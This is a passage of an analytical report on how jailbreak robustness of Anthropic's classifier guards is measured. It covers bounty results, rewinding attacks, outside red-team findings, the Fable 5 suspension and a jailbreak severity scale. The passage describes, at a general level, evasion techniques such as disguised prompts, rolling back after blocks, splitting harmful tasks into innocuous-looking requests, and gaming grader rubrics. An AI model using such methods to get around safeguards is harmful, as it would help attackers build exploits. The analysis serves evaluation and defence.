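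| Design | Model behind it | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| First two-stage design | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

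The last column is a rough calculation that treats every query as an independent chance to find a vulnerability. The ranges overlap almost completely. If a tester had found one more vulnerability in the final system, its rate would have been 0.0101 and it would have looked slightly worse than the two designs before it.

Even the evidence that the newest design is more robust than the oldest is weak. If the two were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the newest would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs as a group, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no more robust than the oldest, a gap that large would occur only about 4% or 5% of the time. Reading the prompt and answer together probably helped, but we can't tell from these counts which of the newer designs is the most robust.

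Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. None found an attack that drew answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model's. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues point out is the longest time to a first vulnerability for any of the four designs. But even if the guards are equally good, the shortest of 13 search times will usually be shorter than a single search time, so the comparison favours the system with the fewest finds.

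The other discovery times are hard to compare because they cover different sets of attacks. Four attacks got answers to all eight questions from the oldest design, taking 27 hours on average. One attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The first two-stage design's average of 33 hours covers all its high-risk vulnerabilities, including those that yielded answers to only six or seven questions. The testers estimated all these times themselves.

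### How testers spend their queries

A rate per thousand queries also depends on the testers' habits. Suppose two people each spend 30 hours testing the same guard and each find one vulnerability. One plans carefully and sends 300 queries, while the other runs a script that sends 30,000. The first has a rate of 3.3 per thousand and the second 0.033.

The final system's testers sent about 114 queries an hour, or one every 32 seconds, which suggests many quick retries or some use of software. They found one vulnerability in 1,736 hours. Neither queries nor hours is clearly the right measure, but an improvement on both would be more convincing than an improvement on queries alone.

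Anthropic also changed the programme between the second and third designs. Queries no longer used up testers' credits, which probably encouraged more queries per idea and so lowered the rate. Testers also received the old questions and their rubrics for practice, which probably made them better at the task and so raised the rate. The top reward rose to $35,000, but attacks that answered only some of the questions earned less than before, so testers had less reason to report an attack that worked on six questions.

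Four of the eight questions changed as well. In the first bounty programme, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a different set of questions could easily change the count. Bin Safi found that changing the benchmark while keeping the same grader shifted the share of replies that weren't refusals by 15.3 percentage points.

Even the number of queries depends partly on the guard. Cunningham and colleagues counted only the queries of users whom the guard had refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who were using the free access for something else. This count would also exclude a tester skilled enough to pass the guard 96% of the time.

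### Universal jailbreaks from outside the programme

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that no single attack on the first two-stage design got the model to answer all the questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. It adds in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this design, using substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote is therefore better evidence of what a well-equipped attacker could do than the main result, which covers what bounty hunters found in a few hundred thousand queries.

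The footnote concerns the earlier, two-stage design, which has a 0.036% refusal rate. This is easy to miss because the paper's conference listing calls that design "production-grade", while the published paper uses the term for the later system with the probe. The fact that the footnote concerns the earlier system doesn't show that the later one would hold up against the same experts, and Anthropic has confirmed that UK AISI's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers would have met the bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak.

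McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *STACK* that an attacker can get past a layered defense by getting past each layer separately.

### When a pass costs answer quality

An attacker who gets past a guard may still receive a poor answer. If the request is disguised, the main model has to work out what it means and may have to disguise its answer too, which probably makes it less able to get the science right.

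Cunningham and colleagues measured how much disguising a prompt worsens the model's answers, using GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced biology, chemistry and physics. The questions are harmless, so any drop in the score comes from the disguise and not from a refusal to help. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right. Its score fell to 32.3% when the researchers put the questions in the form that one known attack requires, and to 49% when they used the form for another.

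The drop is larger than it looks, because guessing on these four-option questions would score 25%. Claude normally scores about 49 points above guessing, but it scored only 7 points above under the first attack and 24 under the second. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of Claude's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

A count of passes would treat these two attacks as equal. The first would be nearly useless to someone trying to make a weapon, and possibly worse than useless, because a person without training can't tell which of the answers are wrong. But developers can't rely on attacks degrading the answers this much. The two attacks differed by 17 points, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find others that degrade the answers even less.

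The rubrics catch some of this loss, because a confused answer will usually contain fewer of the listed details. But they were built to check whether details are present, so they can miss an error such as putting the right chemical in the wrong step. Giving the model a science test while applying each successful attack would show how far to trust the answers that attack produced.

### Can a model grade the answers?

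Each of these counts relies on language models to write and apply the rubrics. Some evidence supports this method. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful question into smaller ones and scores each separately, which resembles using a rubric. On a mixed set of 400 replies, it agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of failures as successes. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse.

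The gap was wider on the harder set, which had no plain refusals. The published percentages imply that about 10 of the 77 replies that JADES counted as successes were really failures, compared with about 30 of 85 for the JailbreakBench judge. The JADES researchers also created the first set, which may have helped it there, but it ranked highest on the second set too. Mu didn't test Anthropic's grader, so these figures only suggest that its general approach is sound.

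Requiring six answers out of eight also protects well against random grading mistakes. If a grader wrongly accepted 5.8% of failed answers and its mistakes were independent, an attack that failed on all eight questions would have about a one-in-a-million chance of counting as a high-risk vulnerability.

Grading mistakes matter when testers can learn to produce them. After the first bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful testers had mostly exploited the rubrics rather than the guards. Some had reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, and others had obtained answers so long that they touched on many of the listed details. A flaw like this can raise the score on all eight questions at once, and the rule about six answers does not prevent that. Some of the successes in that programme were therefore less serious than their scores suggest.

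Graders can also make the opposite mistake. In the 2025 public demo, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question, apparently because it was itself a safety-trained model reading dangerous text. Most participants resubmitted, and Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader with these faults fixed would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions.

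The demo's grader also gave participants a quick and fairly reliable verdict on whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

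## Claude Fable 5: retrying after a block and grading what gets through

In cybersecurity, attackers can often run the code instead of using such a grader. Anthropic extended its two-stage classifiers to cybersecurity for Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports a test built on flaws in the Firefox browser, in which Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.8, previously the strongest Claude model available to everyone, did so in 8.8%. The guards on Fable 5 are meant to keep the public from using that extra ability.

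### A block that comes with an answer

When the guards flag a request about cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.

An attacker can learn from the notice that the guard reacted, just as they could from a refusal. But they also receive Opus 4.8's response, which a careless tester could record as a pass. If that response is harmful, the safeguards on Opus 4.8 failed, but the attacker got nothing they couldn't have gotten from Opus 4.8 directly.

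The block can also come late. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Fable 5's guards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. A tester who counted turns instead of runs would record many passes in runs that the guards eventually stopped.

One of the safeguards was hidden at first. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic gave up hidden limits after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Anthropic notes in the system card's June 11 changelog that its safeguard against building rival frontier models now switches to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do. Hidden limits cause the same problem for legitimate users as misleading replies do.

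### What rewinding does to a success rate

Anthropic tested the cyber guards with an automated attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 trained only to be helpful. In each run, the attacker had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete one short offensive task. After a block, it could roll the conversation back to an earlier point or start again. The attacker completed 5.4% of the tasks with Fable 5 and 56.6% with Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. The system card rounds these to 5% and 57%, and lists 73% for Opus 4.7. Both Opus targets ran with their own default cyber safeguards.

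Besides allowing extra attempts, rewinding removes the blocked request from the conversation, so neither the main model nor a guard that reads the whole exchange can take it into account. It also preserves the attacker's progress. In an invented example, a task needs five replies, each attempt at a reply has an independent 2% chance of getting through, and the attacker has 400 turns.

| What the attacker can do after a block | Chance of completing the task |
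|---|---|
| Nothing, because the run ends | about 3 in a billion |
| Start again from the beginning | about 1 in a million |
| Return to the last reply that got through | about 90% |

The guard is equally strict in all three cases. A success rate with rewinding therefore measures how often a persistent attacker can assemble a whole task, and it can be high even if nearly every request fails. The 56.6% for Opus 4.8 does not mean that more than half of harmful requests got through.

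The gap between the two models' success rates is also hard to convert into a difference in how strict their guards are. If every task worked like the invented one, a success rate of 56.6% would correspond to about 1.3% of attempts getting through, and 5.4% to about 0.5%, so a guard two and a half times as strict would have cut the success rate tenfold. But Fable 5's guards may instead have stopped most tasks completely and hardly hindered a few others. Anthropic's explanation of the remaining 5% suggests this second possibility, since some of the tasks were reportedly simple and had legitimate uses.

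Anthropic chose tasks that models like Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. Anthropic calls the tasks realistic in the system card, but in the launch post it describes them as mostly simple and not representative of real cyber use. Some only required encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic adds that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

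A simple task is easier to split into requests that look harmless, so 5.4% may overstate how often the same attacker would complete a long operation. Completing a simple task also gives an attacker little that older models couldn't provide. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether someone could extract the advanced exploit-writing that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.

The test also leaves out the risk of a ban. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

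### Two jailbreaks in 100,000 attempts, and one within hours

Human attackers had less success in two competitions that Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan. In the public one, they attacked Opus 4.8 behind guards very similar to Fable 5's. By June 5 they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took around 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks, each effective on only one of the simpler tasks. In the private competition they attacked Fable 5 itself, and none of their 2,000 submissions succeeded.

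Two successes in 100,000 attempts is a rate of 0.002% per attempt, while the 5.4% is a share of tasks with up to 400 turns each. Anthropic also points out that the participants couldn't rewind after a block and had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks. The private result is weaker evidence than it looks, because zero successes in 2,000 submissions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%, 75 times the rate in the public competition.

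UK AISI tested the launch version of Fable 5's cyber guards with manual and automated methods. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model uses software tools, and it sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps. They could not yet reliably get the model to complete a whole long task.

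This may be consistent with the competition results, because participants there had to complete a task and UK AISI's interim jailbreak might not have counted as a success. The findings show that a test with known attacks can establish little. Another outside tester tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the harmful single-turn requests. UK AISI developed its own technique and got answers to requests of that kind within hours.

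UK AISI warned that its results were interim, that the testing period was compressed and that it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. It said the time and effort involved did not measure Fable 5's relative robustness and were not directly comparable with those in its tests of other models. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions the result right after a universal jailbreak that UK AISI found in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It uses both to argue that jailbreaks have become easier to find, but a reader could easily mistake the two times for a ranking of the models.

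Trajectory Labs, a testing company, took longer but got a more complete result. It spent five days adapting a strategy that had worked on an earlier version of the guards to the launch version, then used Opus 4.8 behind those guards to exploit a Firefox flaw. The attack worked on a task from Anthropic's own capability tests, so it was more serious than an answer to a single question, but it did not work on the other tasks.

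### The safety margin

Some requests that get past Fable 5's guards are ones that Anthropic would be happy for the model to answer. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, are part of professional security testing but could do serious harm.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find, mostly help defenders.
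- Benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws.

The guards are meant to block the first two groups. They also block a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones, because Anthropic deliberately set the boundary beyond those two groups. Anthropic calls the extra area the safety margin.

The margin gives the guard room for error. Suppose a harmful request normally scores 0.6 and a disguise lowers its score to 0.4. The disguised request would pass a guard with a threshold of 0.5, but lowering the threshold to 0.2 would block it, along with every harmless request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so the low success rate in the rewinding test came partly from a setting that also blocks more legitimate requests. SC Media quotes the IBM security researcher Valentina Palmiotti, who complained that the model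 rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post.

A pass inside the margin is a classifier error, because Anthropic set the classifier to block such requests, but the answer does little harm. The number of bypasses is therefore a poor measure of safety. In another invented example, testers send a guard 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 low-risk ones. With no margin, the guard is meant to allow the low-risk requests, so the testers count only the 20 harmful ones that get through. With a wide margin, the guard is meant to block both kinds, and 5 harmful and 50 low-risk requests get through. The testers now report 55 bypasses, although the guard blocks 15 more harmful requests.

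The margin also lets a developer play down an embarrassing result. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Outsiders can judge such a dispute only if the developer has published where real harm begins. Anthropic published its detailed lists after Fable 5 returned to service in July, so people didn't have them when they first argued about these cases.

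### Why Fable 5 went offline

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration cited national security and feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models.

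The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had used a prompting technique to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only reached routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

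If those tests are right, the answers in the report added almost nothing to what attackers already had. The tests are weaker evidence about the technique itself, which might have worked on more dangerous requests. UK AISI's jailbreak, for example, went from single answers to several malicious steps in about two days. Anthropic says the Amazon technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but outsiders couldn't easily check this at the time. On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS described the finding's severity as contested. Anthropic had called it a potential narrow jailbreak, and the administration had stressed that it came from a highly credible partner.

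That same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had worked with the government and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

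With the repair, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. An attacker who uses the reported technique may therefore get much the same answer, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent it.

### A scale from 0 to 4

The dispute might have been shorter if both sides had had an agreed way to grade the jailbreak. After the redeployment, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

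- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero.

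The sum gives a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, a narrow technique uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the other axes aren't scored.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe if no other tool could have found it. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produces the same output is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the other worked examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and an example of SQL injection (an attack on databases)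 like those in ordinary tutorials is CJS-0.

Under a yes-or-no test, all of these would count as jailbreaks. Such a test is not much use to a government, because Anthropic and CNAS both expect people to keep finding jailbreaks, so every model will eventually fail it. A government that relied on the test alone would have to withdraw every model or none. Grading also makes people state what they disagree about. In the Amazon case, they could have argued about capability gain and tested it by giving the same task to other models.

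But the zero-gain rule brings back a yes-or-no decision where judgement matters most. A public technique may be easy to use and work on many tasks, but its high scores on the other three axes count only if reviewers decide that it gives attackers at least a slight advantage over existing tools. Otherwise it is rated CJS-0. Their decision depends on which tools they compare it with and how much expert help those tools need.

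The baseline also changes as other companies release models. If five models can all write the same exploit once jailbroken, each developer can point to the other four and report no capability gain. Each jailbreak would count as informational, even though attackers as a group had gained a new ability. A scale like this can guide the response to a single finding, but someone also has to track how the baseline changes.

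Anthropic has an interest in the result. In June it defended Fable 5 by arguing that weaker models could do the same things, and under its scale that argument is enough to put a jailbreak at the lowest level. By Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon finding would probably be CJS-0. There is some protection against bias, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale and other laboratories can repeat a comparison between models. The rule that reviewers can't lower a provisional level helps less, because a developer that wanted a low level could give low scores on the axes.

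CNAS proposes that the government do the assessing. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several companies and grade it on four axes of their own. Three of these resemble Anthropic's:

| What reviewers grade | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks it works on | Breadth | Universality |
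| How far it can spread | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Effort needed to use it in an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long task | No separate axis | Depth |

A depth score would have been useful for UK AISI's findings, because the main change over two days was from single answers to steps in a longer task. Government reviewers would also have conflicts of interest. Bove notes that the Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Publishing the scores on each axis, with the evidence for them, would let others check either side's judgement.

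### Fable 5.1 and a changed boundary

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and repeated the rewinding test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model explains that each task takes place in an isolated environment, where a program checks whether the attacker achieved the goal, such as encrypting a particular directory, so success doesn't depend on a judge's impression of the model's replies. Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven and ran the test eight times for each of four models. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Because the tasks changed, the new results can't be compared directly with the 5.4% from June.

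The policy also changed. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but still blocks looking for them in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to do. A request that counted as a bypass in June could therefore be allowed in September, and fewer reported bypasses might reflect the new policy rather than a better guard.

In the two-round study mentioned earlier, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a panel of judges confirmed each success. The two kinds of attack that Franco ran against all three models succeeded 2.7% of the time on Fable 5, 5.8% on Opus 4.8 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1. These rates seem to contradict Anthropic's finding, but the study covers ten categories of harm, and attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often on subjects such as psychological manipulation, which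 the cyber guards don't cover. The rates for both Fable models were close to zero on developing exploits and ransomware. The attacks on Fable 5.1 also came from a newer attacking model, which may explain part of the increase from Fable 5.

Franco's figures also show that when an attacking model searched through many versions of a prompt, Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 mostly because it replied less often. Fable 5 replied to 56% of attempts and Opus 4.8 to 91%. Among the attempts that drew a reply, the success rates were almost the same, at 9.7% and 10.1%. The prompts Fable 5 answered may have been milder, though, so the comparison doesn't prove that the two models are equally vulnerable once a prompt gets through.

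In the September card, Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1. This is a weaker claim than it made in June, when it reported no universal jailbreaks, because a universal jailbreak might not count as critical if it is hard to find or gives attackers little new ability.

The September tests by Trajectory Labs show how much can depend on grading. Its testers spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in one, the model had only found and fixed a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and had never shown Fable 5.1 the overall goal. Six of these produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only after a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

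Fable 5.1's guards failed in all 11 sessions if every pass counts as a failure, but they may have followed Anthropic's policy throughout, since each request was acceptable. Even so, four sessions ended with a working exploit, so a guard can follow its policy on every request and still contribute to an attack. How much Fable 5.1 contributed depends on what the weaker model could have done without it. Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce comparable results on their own, and it could test this by giving them the same four tasks.
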